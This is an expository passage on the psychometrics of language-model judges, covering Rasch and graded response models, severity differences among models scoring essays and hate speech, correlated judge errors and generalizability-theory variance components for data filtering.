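A separation reliability near 1 is good for the examples being rated, but for raters it means that they clearly differ in severity. It was 0.98 for the raters in the writing test, despite their training.

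If the model fits poorly, an analyst can add terms, for example to let the thresholds vary. Niu and colleagues describe a version with separate thresholds for each dimension, and the thresholds can also vary by rater. A rater with a central tendency would then have a low bottom threshold and a high top one, so a wide range of quality would get middling scores.

The Rasch model can also include an interaction term, which adjusts a rater's severity for one dimension or one kind of material. A judge may be strict about accuracy and lenient about style, and a single severity would average the two. Sachdeva estimated an interaction for each of nine language models on each of ten survey questions, and 30 of the 90 were statistically significant. On the question that asked directly about hate speech, all nine models gave higher ratings than their overall severity predicted. On the questions about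 dehumanization, violence and genocide, they generally gave lower ratings than predicted. Severity can also vary with quality, as the essay audit found on some sets of essays, in which case a single number can't describe a judge's severity.

### Models that relax Rasch's assumptions

Even with these additions, the many-facet model treats all raters as equally consistent. Other models let raters differ in how sharply they distinguish good examples from bad ones. The graded response model, which is older than the many-facet model, compares the chance of scoring at least $k$ with the chance of scoring less:

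$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}\geq k)}{P(\text{score}<k)}=a(\theta-b_k)$$

Here $b_k$ is the quality at which the chance of a score of $k$ or more is 50%, and $a$, the discrimination, sets how quickly that chance rises with quality around that point. An example half a logit above $b_4$ has a 62% chance of at least a 4 if $a$ is 1, and an 82% chance if $a$ is 3. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses this model to examine how consistent judges are across prompts and how closely they match human assessments of quality.

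The model loses its invariance when discrimination can vary between raters. With a discrimination of 2, one more logit of quality multiplies the odds of a higher score by 7.4, but with a discrimination of 0.5 it multiplies them by only 1.6. The plain total is also no longer a sufficient summary, because scores from a sharper rater count for more. This weighting will often help data selection, but unless the analyst supplies outside evidence of quality, raters get a high discrimination by following the panel's consensus. If one judge catches factual errors that the others miss, the model may give it a low discrimination, as if it were noisy.

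*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) combines several extensions of the basic model. Each rater has a discrimination and a separate severity on each dimension, and can also be biased for or against a particular subject. The variance of those biases measures how inconsistent the rater is. Another term lets a subject be better on one dimension than its overall quality predicts, so if ten raters all notice the same strength, the model doesn't count their ratings as ten separate pieces of evidence about overall quality.

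The dynamic version of the model also accounts for the order of rating. It lets the quality of one subject shift the rater's severity for the next, and a positive coefficient means that the rater is stricter after a good subject. It also lets discrimination change over a session, for instance rising as raters warm up and falling as they tire.

Mignemi and colleagues designed the model for human raters. A language model that rates each example in a fresh call can't react to the previous example and doesn't tire. An order effect is more plausible when one rating prompt contains several responses, as in *UltraFeedback*, where GPT-4 scored four at a time.

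### Are language models independent raters?

Fitting any of these models involves multiplying the probabilities of all the individual scores. This is correct only if the scores are independent once the model's terms are accounted for. Language-model ratings can violate this assumption in at least two ways.

Repeated calls to a judge should not be counted as new raters. If a judge gives an example a 4 ten times and the scores are entered as independent, the estimate looks about three times as precise as it would with one score, although all ten may reflect the same misreading. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore used only the first of the three calls to calculate fit. Infit still ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, so the scores were much more predictable than the model allows. The paper attributes this to dependence between the scores. It therefore treats its Rasch results as a description rather than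 a full measurement model, and checks every conclusion about severity against the raw averages.

The variation between repeated calls also depends partly on sampling temperature, a setting chosen by the developer that controls how random a language model's output is. In the same audit, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of this variation, depending on the judge. One judge gave identical scores every time at temperature 0. This bears on Michell's complaint that Rasch distances come from error, because a developer can change the amount of error in a language model's scores by changing the temperature.

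Different judges can also make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

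$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx 2.18$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli found a similar figure, 1.99 effective votes, when the judges chose the better of two responses. That task is closer to preference data, but neither task used quality scores. If errors in quality scores were as strongly correlated as those on the sentence pairs, the standard error of a nine-judge average would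 be about twice what it would be if the errors were independent.

Errors that judges share can distort the quality estimates as well as make them look too precise. In a Rasch analysis, latent quality is whatever the panel's scores have in common. If all the judges favour long answers, long answers get higher quality estimates. Each judge still fits the model well because the others share the preference, and the variation it causes counts as real variance in the separation reliability.

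### A reliable scale that people only partly share

Cong and colleagues' study of news summaries shows that a panel can be much more precise than it is close to people's judgments. Seventeen open-weight language models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated the same summaries. The researchers fitted separate Rasch models to the human and language-model scores. Comparing the two fits can show whether both groups order the summaries in the same way, but not which group is stricter, because each fit has its own zero.

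Separation reliability was 0.948 for the language models and 0.859 for the people. Much of that difference may reflect the number of scores, since each summary received 68 from the models and 32 from the people. With 68 human scores per summary, the human figure would rise to about 0.93 if precision improved at the usual rate. But the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.372. Random error can't account for this, because two panels with these reliabilities should correlate at about 0.90 if they measured the same property.

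The choice of human panel affected the rank correlation more than the judges' size did. Keeping only the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters raised the correlation from 0.371 to 0.408, and comparing those seven with the three experts alone raised it to 0.688. A developer who checked the same judges against a panel of mostly crowd workers would have formed a much lower opinion of them than one who checked them against experts.

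Cong and colleagues also asked whether people and language models find the same cases hard to rate. Their measure, residual hardness, is the average size of the residuals for one summary on one dimension:

$$H=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}|x_r-E_r|$$

The sum runs over the $R$ raters in a group. Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension, the human and language-model values had a rank correlation of 0.089. The correlation was 0.092 between the larger judges and the experts, so even the groups that ordered the summaries similarly had difficulty with different cases. We count a case as hard if its value was above the group's median. The biggest difference was on consistency, where 74.7% of ratings were hard for the language models and 50.8% for the people. On coherence, 34.8% were hard for the language models and 57.3% for the people.

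Residual hardness can be high even when a summary isn't hard to judge. Suppose a fluent summary invents its facts, and every judge gives it 5 for coherence, fluency and relevance and 1 for consistency. If the dimensions are equally difficult and the judges equally severe, the fitted model predicts a 4 on each. The residual hardness for consistency is then 3, although the judges agree completely and may all be right. The discrepancy arises because the model uses a single quality estimate for all four dimensions.

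Cong and colleagues accept that high residual hardness may reflect structure missing from the model as well as disagreement between raters. Their check suggests that missing structure matters more for the language models. Residual hardness closely tracked disagreement among people, where its rank correlation with a weighted measure of agreement was between −0.83 and −0.87, compared with −0.37 to −0.62 among the language models. Adding an interaction between rater and dimension left the match between human and language-model hardness weak, but that interaction can't account for a summary that is good on three dimensions and bad on the fourth.

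Simple features of the text, such as its length and number of digits, helped somewhat to predict which cases were easy for people but hard for the language models. A classifier built on them ranked such a case above another case 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is probably too weak to decide which training examples need human review. Looking at the raw scores is a better start. If raters disagree about accuracy, the developer can clarify the rubric or pay for more ratings. If they agree but the Rasch model still predicts their accuracy scores badly, accuracy needs its own scale.

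## How much do language-model raters differ in severity?

When language models mark student essays, the strictest and most lenient can differ by more than a fifth of the scoring scale, even if their scores correlate about equally well with those of human markers. The main evidence comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, an essay audit that independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli released in August 2026. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the main data.

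### Twelve models mark the same essays

The audit's 977 Portuguese essays are practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Markers score each essay on five skills, giving each skill 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. The human scores come from websites that correct students' practice essays, and the dataset doesn't identify the markers. Another 1,400 English essays come from ASAP, a public collection released for a scoring competition in 2012. Two trained raters scored each English essay.

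The 12 models came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, and each scored every essay three times. They used a written rubric, and their answers were limited to 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before scoring. Claude Sonnet 4 has no English scores because its provider cut off access partway through the study.

In this table, a negative number means the model was stricter than the human markers. The English figures are averages over four sets of essays.

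| Model | Severity, Portuguese (points out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores, Portuguese | Severity, English (% of score range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | – |
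| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient and strictest models were 219 points apart, with a 95% confidence interval of 212 to 226. A gap covering the same share of a 1 to 5 scale would be about 0.9 points. These are the two most extreme models, and two picked at random from the table differ by only 75 points on average.

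The correlations with human scores all fall between 0.47 and 0.56 and are almost useless for judging severity. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have a correlation of 0.53, but their average scores are 149 points apart.

The correlations are low partly because the human scores are unreliable. The English essays each have two human scores, which correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the essay set. The best model on each set correlated at 0.51 to 0.69 with one of the human raters. On one set, its scores correlated more strongly with that rater's than the second human's did.

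Eleven of the 12 models were stricter than the Portuguese markers. But if the websites mark generously to encourage students, the models would look strict even if they applied the official standard correctly. Generous marking would not affect the 219-point spread between the models.

### Are trained people closer together?

The mean scores of the two human raters of the English essays differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the set, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15% to 33%. Eleven raters will usually have a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. For two raters, the standard deviation is the gap between them divided by √2. On the first set, the human gap of 0.7% gives a standard deviation of 0.5%, compared with about 7% for the models. Across the four sets, the models' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times the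 human one.

The figure of "8 to 15 times" is unreliable and may well be too high. A standard deviation estimated from two values is very rough. Large testing programmes also tend to divide the marking among many people, and if the first and second scores in ASAP each pool the work of several markers, differences between strict and lenient individuals would have cancelled out. Other studies found larger differences between trained raters. In the German writing test, for example, they were large enough to affect many candidates' grades. The models in the audit probably still differed more than trained raters usually do.

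### Low severity can mean flagging more

Sachdeva compared nine language models with human annotators, using a corpus in which 11,143 people had answered ten questions about the hatefulness of online comments. The models rated 70 of these comments. More than 200 people had rated each of the 70, so the comments' positions on the human scale were well established.

All nine models were less severe than the median human, which on this scale means they flagged comments more readily. The estimates ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. This gap of 1.09 logits means that Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of any two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

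The effect of a rater's severity on a dataset depends on what the scale measures. A less severe rater gives higher scores, so a developer who keeps examples with high quality scores will keep more of them, while one who removes examples with high hatefulness scores will keep fewer.

Most models in both studies were harsher than people in the everyday sense, giving essays lower marks and finding more hatefulness in comments. This doesn't seem to be a general rule for rating training data. In the DEITA experiments, for instance, ChatGPT's ratings were nearly all very high when it rated examples one at a time.

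Sachdeva then repeated the analysis with 33 models and compared their severities with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The correlation was 0.52, so more capable models tended to flag less. Since the nine main models all flagged more readily than the median human, this trend would bring models closer to people. The trend might come from changes in training over time, the spread of reasoning models or better judgment of borderline cases, but the data can't separate these explanations.

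A correlation of 0.52 accounts for only 27% of the variance in severity, and models from the same company could differ widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest capability score of the nine main models, but GPT-5.4 was slightly closer to the median human. The essay audit didn't test whether severity was linked to capability. Price was a poor guide to severity in that audit, since the inexpensive Nova Lite (−148 points) was almost as strict as the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.6 (−147).

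### When models match human raters

Some models come close to human severity. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) examines 120 pieces of writing by 30 American college students of Mandarin. Each student wrote two stories and two email replies, using tasks from the Advanced Placement (AP) Chinese exam. Two certified human raters and ten language models scored each piece from 0 to 6, both overall and separately for task completion, delivery and language use.

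These are the severities for the overall score, in logits. Zero is the average severity of all 12 raters, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.11.

| Rater | Severity |
|---|---|
| Human 2 | −0.81 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.30 |
| Human 1 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.10 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 0.02 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.10 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.23 |
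| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 |

Seven of the ten models were within 0.3 logits of the first human in severity, while the second human was 0.61 logits more lenient. Replacing the first human with the second would therefore have changed the scores more than replacing the first human with any of those seven models. Gemini 2.0 was the clear exception, averaging 2.5 out of 6, compared with 3.5 for the first human and 3.9 for the second.

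The match may have been closer because the first human had prepared the models with scored examples and advice on how to apply the rubric. Jiao and colleagues didn't test the same models without this preparation, so its effect is unknown. The match was weaker on the three separate scores. When the researchers analysed these scores together, both humans were more lenient than all ten models, and the two humans differed by only 0.08 logits.

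The study is too small to show which model is best. Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) warn against using the results to rank the models in the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*. They also collected the scores over about a year and a half, as new models came out, and all ten models are now old.

*Judging the Judges* (2026), presented at the annual meeting of the American Educational Research Association, compared one language model with a human expert on an English Language Arts assessment. The model's overall severity was close to the expert's, and their scores agreed well. But the model was more lenient about how students developed their ideas and stricter about spelling, grammar and other conventions.

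### Severity is not one number per model

Compared with the first human rater, several models in the Mandarin study were also stricter on language use than on task completion. DeepSeek V3 was 0.21 logits stricter than that rater on task completion and 1.17 logits stricter on language use. ChatGPT 4o was 0.31 logits stricter on task completion and 1.03 on language use. Other models did not show this pattern, and ChatGPT 3.5 was closer to the human rater on language use than on task completion.

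A rater can match human raters overall and still be a poor substitute for them if the selection rule uses separate scores. Suppose a filter keeps only answers that score at least 4 on both ideas and language. If the rater is too strict on language, the filter will reject good answers no matter how lenient the rater is on ideas.

A model's severity can change even between two tasks of the same kind. On the first email task in Jiao and colleagues' study, ChatGPT 3.5 gave an average score of 4.30, one point above the first human rater's 3.30. On the second, it gave an average of 3.13, against the human's 3.73. A developer who had checked ChatGPT 3.5 on only one of these tasks would have corrected its scores on the other in the wrong direction.

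The table from the essay audit shows the same instability on a larger scale. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient model on the Portuguese essays, but on the English ones it scored below the human raters by 19.1% of the scoring range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest model in Portuguese but in the middle of the group in English. For the 11 models with scores in both languages, the two severity orders have a rank correlation of only 0.32.

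Those two collections differ in language, scoring scale, students and human markers, any of which could explain the change. Sunkavalli tested the effect of the scoring scale separately by asking the models to give 125 of the Portuguese essays a single score from 0 to 1,000 instead of five separate scores. This shifted their severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model. For several models, the shift was as large as the change between the two collections. Setting the sampling temperature to 0 had little effect, changing no model's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

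In the hate-speech study, severity varied with the question, which is why 30 of the 90 interactions described earlier were significant. Chance would produce only about nine, even at the loosest significance level marked in the study. For example, one comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the local language. About 65% of people rated it dehumanizing, but only 22% of the language models did. Another comment described violence against disabled people. Roughly 88% of each group rated it violent, but 75% of the people and 11% of the models rated it as a call to kill a large group. Sachdeva suggests that the models interpret the most serious questions more literally than people do, while applying the general label "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group.

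Severity also depended on whom a comment was about. For this test, the nine models rated 5,990 comments about 14 groups defined by gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexuality. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, the model's severity toward the group differed significantly from its overall severity. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. The more capable models generally flagged comments about Black people less readily than predicted, while the less capable ones flagged them more readily.

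The test of groups used far more comments than the test of questions, so it could detect smaller effects. The counts of 82 of 126 and 30 of 90 therefore don't show that the group matters more than the question. The baseline is also the human scale, and human annotators have biases of their own. If people underrated the hatefulness of comments about Muslims, a model that rated those comments correctly would appear too ready to flag them.

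None of these studies tested whether a model is stricter about some kinds of training example than others, but there is reason to suspect it. When ChatGPT filtered the Alpaca dataset, it removed a larger share of the coding examples than of the rest. The coding examples may have been worse, or ChatGPT may have been stricter about code. A single correction for ChatGPT's overall severity would not distinguish between these explanations. To find out which is right, people would have to score a sample of both the coding examples and the others.

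### Does severity change which rater looks best?

The judge model that agrees best with people may only look best because its severity is close to theirs. Sunkavalli tested whether this was so with the Portuguese essays. The test measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which a disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

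The test used half of the essays to estimate how far each model's average on each skill was from the human average. It then subtracted these differences from the model's scores on the other half, rounded the results to permitted scores and ranked the models again. The order changed for 16 of the 66 pairs of models, but the largest reversal was 0.029. Shuffling the corrections among the models showed that reversals of up to 0.107 could easily occur by chance. The audit therefore found no reliable evidence that severity changes the ranking of raters, although severity does affect how many essays pass a cutoff.

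This null result does not rule out reversals of less than about 0.11, which the test could not have detected. Before any correction, the five best models on the second half of the essays were within 0.031 of each other, so even their original order was uncertain.

The choice of statistic affected how the models ranked. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest weighted kappa on those essays, ahead of much more expensive models, but its correlation with the human scores on all 977 essays tied for ninth of 12. Differences in severity, and in how widely raters spread their scores, lower weighted kappa but not correlation.

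## How does generalizability theory find the sources of unreliable scores?

Severity is only one reason an example's score might change with a different rater. Two raters can be equally strict on average and still disagree about which examples are good, and a single rater can change its score when called again. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each of these sources contributes to the variation in scores. It then predicts how reliable the scores would be with more raters or more calls.

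### Splitting a score into parts

The theory works best with a crossed design, in which every rater scores every example, preferably more than once. Suppose two raters each score three examples twice. This table gives the average of each rater's two scores for each example.

| Example | Rater X | Rater Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

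Rater X gave B a 5 on the first call and a 3 on the second. We can write the 5 as a sum:

$$5=\underbrace{3.5}_{\text{overall average}}-\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{B is weak}}+\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{X is lenient}}+\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{X favours B}}+\underbrace{1}_{\text{this call}}$$

X favouring B is an interaction between rater and example. B scores half a point below the overall average and X is half a point lenient, so we would expect X to average 3.5 on B, but X averages 4.

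A variance component measures how much one of these parts varies. The interactions in the table contain noise from individual calls, so a program estimates their component by taking their variance and subtracting the variance of a single call divided by the number of calls. In a small study the estimate can be negative, and analysts usually replace it with zero.

If each rater scores each example only once, rater-by-example interaction can't be separated from noise. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from several providers score the same texts on a range of properties. On average, differences between the texts accounted for 34.4% of the variance in scores, although the figure for sentiment was 74%. The rest came from differences in the models' severity and from a remainder that mixes lasting disagreements between models with random variation.

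### Two coefficients for two uses

The 12 models in *LLM Judges as Raters* scored every Portuguese essay three times, so all the variance components can be separated. These are the published components, in squared points on the 1,000-point scale.

| Source | What it measures | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | Differences between essays on the same writing task | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Writing task | Differences between tasks in average score | 836 | 3.5% |
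| Rater | Severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Rater by writing task | Severity that changes with the task | 245 | 1.0% |
| Rater by essay | Raters ordering the essays differently | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated call | One rater scoring the same essay differently | 1,877 | 7.8% |

If we compare essays on a single task, the essay component is the signal. What counts as error depends on the use of the scores. For ranking, a rater's severity doesn't matter if it affects every essay equally. The generalizability coefficient therefore counts only the rater-by-essay and call components as error:

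$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{essay}}}{n_r}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{call}}}{n_r n_c}}$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of raters whose scores we average and $n_c$ is the number of calls to each. The dependability coefficient adds severity to the error:

$$\Phi=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{task}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{essay}}}{n_r}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{call}}}{n_r n_c}}$$

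The published variance components give a generalizability coefficient of 0.72 and a dependability coefficient of 0.59 for one call to a randomly drawn rater. We should expect the scores of two such raters to correlate at roughly 0.72. The dependability coefficient corresponds to a typical error of 98 points out of 1,000.

A developer needs the first coefficient if one rater scores the whole pool and the developer keeps the top k examples. The second is needed for applying a cutoff, or for keeping the top k when the pool is divided between raters, because an example that happens to go to a strict rater then drops in the ranking.

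### What would more raters or more calls achieve?

A decision study puts other values of $n_r$ and $n_c$ into the same formulas. These figures are calculations from the published components.

| Raters | Calls to each | Total calls | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
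| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Adding a second rater improves both coefficients more than any number of extra calls to the first. Repeated calls average out only the call component, while the rater's severity and its bias for or against particular essays remain in every call.

The relative sizes of the components could be different for training data. All eight writing tasks in the audit asked for the same kind of exam essay, which may be why the rater-by-task component is so small. In a pool that mixes code, mathematics and conversation, raters have more opportunity to be strict about one kind of example and lenient about another.

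Some published decompositions describe the uncertainty in an average score, whereas a data filter decides on one example at a time. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate the safety of 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, disagreement about particular responses for another 16.7%, and noise between repeated calls for less than 0.5%. The noise contributed so little because it cancels out when many calls are averaged. For a single response, Messing found that the noise was large.

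### Why one rater can look so consistent

Sunkavalli also reports that nine of the 12 models reach a reliability of 0.80 with one call, and that the other three, all from Amazon's Nova family, reach it with two. These figures are compatible with the 0.72 and 0.59 above because they measure self-consistency, or how well a rater's scores would match its own scores on another occasion. The formula counts only call-to-call variation as error:

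$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}+\sigma^2_{\text{call}}/n_c}$$

The pooled components give 0.88 for one call. The audit uses each model's own call-to-call variance, which differs about sixfold between models. It calls the result "dependability", but the formula omits severity and the rater-by-essay interaction, so it isn't the dependability coefficient defined above.

A rater can be consistent with itself and still be inaccurate. On the English essays, Sunkavalli measured how far each model's scores typically were from human scores, and compared that error with the typical difference between two trained human raters. The best model's error was smaller than the human difference on one of the four essay sets, at 2.63 points compared with 2.74. On another set, the model's error was 3.54 points and the human difference was 1.88.

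Much of the call-to-call variation comes from the sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 raised the cheaper models' self-consistency to between 0.90 and 1.00 with a single call. But even if this removed all the call-to-call variation and changed nothing else, the generalizability coefficient for one rater would rise only from 0.72 to 0.80.

The real gain may be smaller because, as Messing points out, a temperature of 0 can hide a rater's uncertainty without resolving it. Suppose a rater assigns a 55% probability to giving an example a 4 and 45% to giving it a 3. At temperature 0 it gives a 4 every time, although its average over many calls at a higher temperature would be 3.55. The difference of 0.45 is the same on every call, so the analysis counts it as part of the rater-by-example interaction.

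A perfect score on repeated calls can mean little. In an early study, *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three small models choose the best of five answers 100 times over and measured the consistency of their choices with McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient. Omega was between 0.42 and 0.80 at the higher temperatures and exactly 1 at temperature 0, for every model and every set of questions. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty warn that a judge can repeat a bad choice indefinitely.

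Software can also create false consistency. When Anand (2026) first measured the reliability of judge models in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned a stored copy of an earlier response. The judges would have looked perfectly self-consistent if Anand had not logged an identifier for each response.

### People and models marking the same exam

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) analysed the scores that two human raters and seven of the ten models gave to what appear to be the same 120 Mandarin texts as in the severity study described earlier. An exam is meant to measure students, so the differences between students are the signal, and the choice of writing task is a source of error. With two raters, and two stories and two emails per student, the generalizability coefficient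 was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the models.

The components show where the difference comes from. These are for the overall score from 0 to 6.

| Component | Stories, people | Stories, models | Emails, people | Emails, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Rater by task | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Student by rater | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
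| Student by rater by task, plus noise | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

The rater component covers only severity that persists from one task to the next, and the models differed less in this than the two people did. This need not contradict the essay audit, because the models' severity also changed with the task. ChatGPT 3.5, for example, was lenient on one email and strict on the other. Adding the first two rows gives the total variance in severity on a single task. On emails it is 0.188 for the models and 0.100 for the people, and on stories it is 0.106 for the models and 0.091 for the people. The human figures are very rough because they come from only two raters.

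The source of variation in the last row contributes most to the models' lower reliability. The models' ratings of particular texts differed much more than the people's did, and averaging over tasks and raters only partly removes these differences.

The reliability of a score depends on what it is meant to measure. A data filter only has to judge the text it is given, not how well the author would do on another task, so we can treat the task as fixed. One model then has a coefficient of 0.54 on stories and 0.65 on emails, compared with 0.75 and 0.85 for one person. If the score is meant to describe the student's writing in general, the models' coefficients fall to 0.39 and 0.29.

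Song and colleagues also tried panels that mixed people and models. A panel of one person and two models was more reliable than a panel of three models. But on emails, one person and one model did better than one person and two models, because a plain average of three scores gives the models two-thirds of the weight.

### Statistics that describe the examples instead of the rater

Many developers have only one judge model and one rating prompt. Classical test theory, an older approach that treats all error as a single quantity, offers statistics that need only one round of scoring and no correct answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested three such statistics, two of them from later extensions of the theory, on material with known correct scores.

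Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from lists of ten facts, so the facts in each answer were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked every answer for the ten facts and returned usable output for 180 answers. It was wrong on 4.72% of the checks, nearly always by crediting a missing fact. The table compares Haiku with a hypothetical scorer that makes no errors. Statistics that need a cutoff use five facts.

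| Statistic | Judge | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index for the cutoff | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |

KR-20 differs by less than 0.001 between the judge and the perfect scorer, and the other two borrowed statistics are higher for the judge. KR-20 measures whether the ten checks tend to pass and fail together, which depends mainly on how much the answers vary in quality. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only the spread of the answers. The close match between the judge and the perfect scorer is partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered within answers. The same number of errors scattered at random would have given a KR-20 of about 0.47.

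The other two statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, are easy to misread as the probability of a correct decision. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the cutoff. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten facts as a sample from a longer list, so it counts some of even a perfect scorer's decisions as wrong because the result might change with ten other facts. That makes sense for an exam, but it has little to do with whether the judge read the answer correctly.

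A developer who uses only one judge and one rating prompt has no variation between raters to analyse. To learn about the judge, the developer must compare its ratings with correct answers, or vary the judge or the prompt. Zhu recommends also computing any such statistic on the correct answers, and reporting how often the judge accepts what it should reject and rejects what it should accept.

A crossed design solves the problem of the missing rater variance, but its coefficients still depend on how much the examples vary in quality. If the audit's essays had half the variance in quality and the same errors, the generalizability coefficient for one rater and one call would fall from 0.72 to 0.56, and the dependability coefficient from 0.59 to 0.42. A developer who has already removed the obviously bad examples can therefore expect the same rater to be less reliable on the rest. The variance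 components are a better guide than the coefficients when moving from one dataset to another.

### What the Rasch model adds

A variance component measures how much raters differ in severity but doesn't identify the severe ones. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* applied both methods to the same human ratings of a test for managers. The Rasch analysis placed the five raters between −1.01 and −0.33 logits, with rater 5 the most lenient. It also found that each rater was consistent enough to keep. Generalizability theory would reduce the five severities to one variance, which helps in planning a panel but can't show which raters to retrain.

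The Rasch model can also correct an individual score for the severity of the rater who gave it. In the audit, a perfect correction would raise the dependability of one call only from 0.59 to about 0.71, because the raters would still disagree about particular essays. A basic Rasch analysis includes this disagreement in the misfit, whereas generalizability theory measures it separately. In the audit, it is almost as large as the variation in severity.

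Generalizability theory analyses the raw scores, so it assumes that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 4 to 5, whereas the Rasch model estimates the thresholds between scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on applying generalizability theory to language models, suggests checking the results against an ordinal model when many scores are at the top or bottom of the scale. This advice applies to most data filters, whose cutoffs are usually near the top.

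### Are a few related models a random sample?

All the coefficients for "a randomly drawn rater" assume that the study's raters are a random sample of those a developer might use, but the 12 models in the audit weren't chosen at random. Six are versions of Claude, three come from Amazon, two from Meta and one from Qwen.

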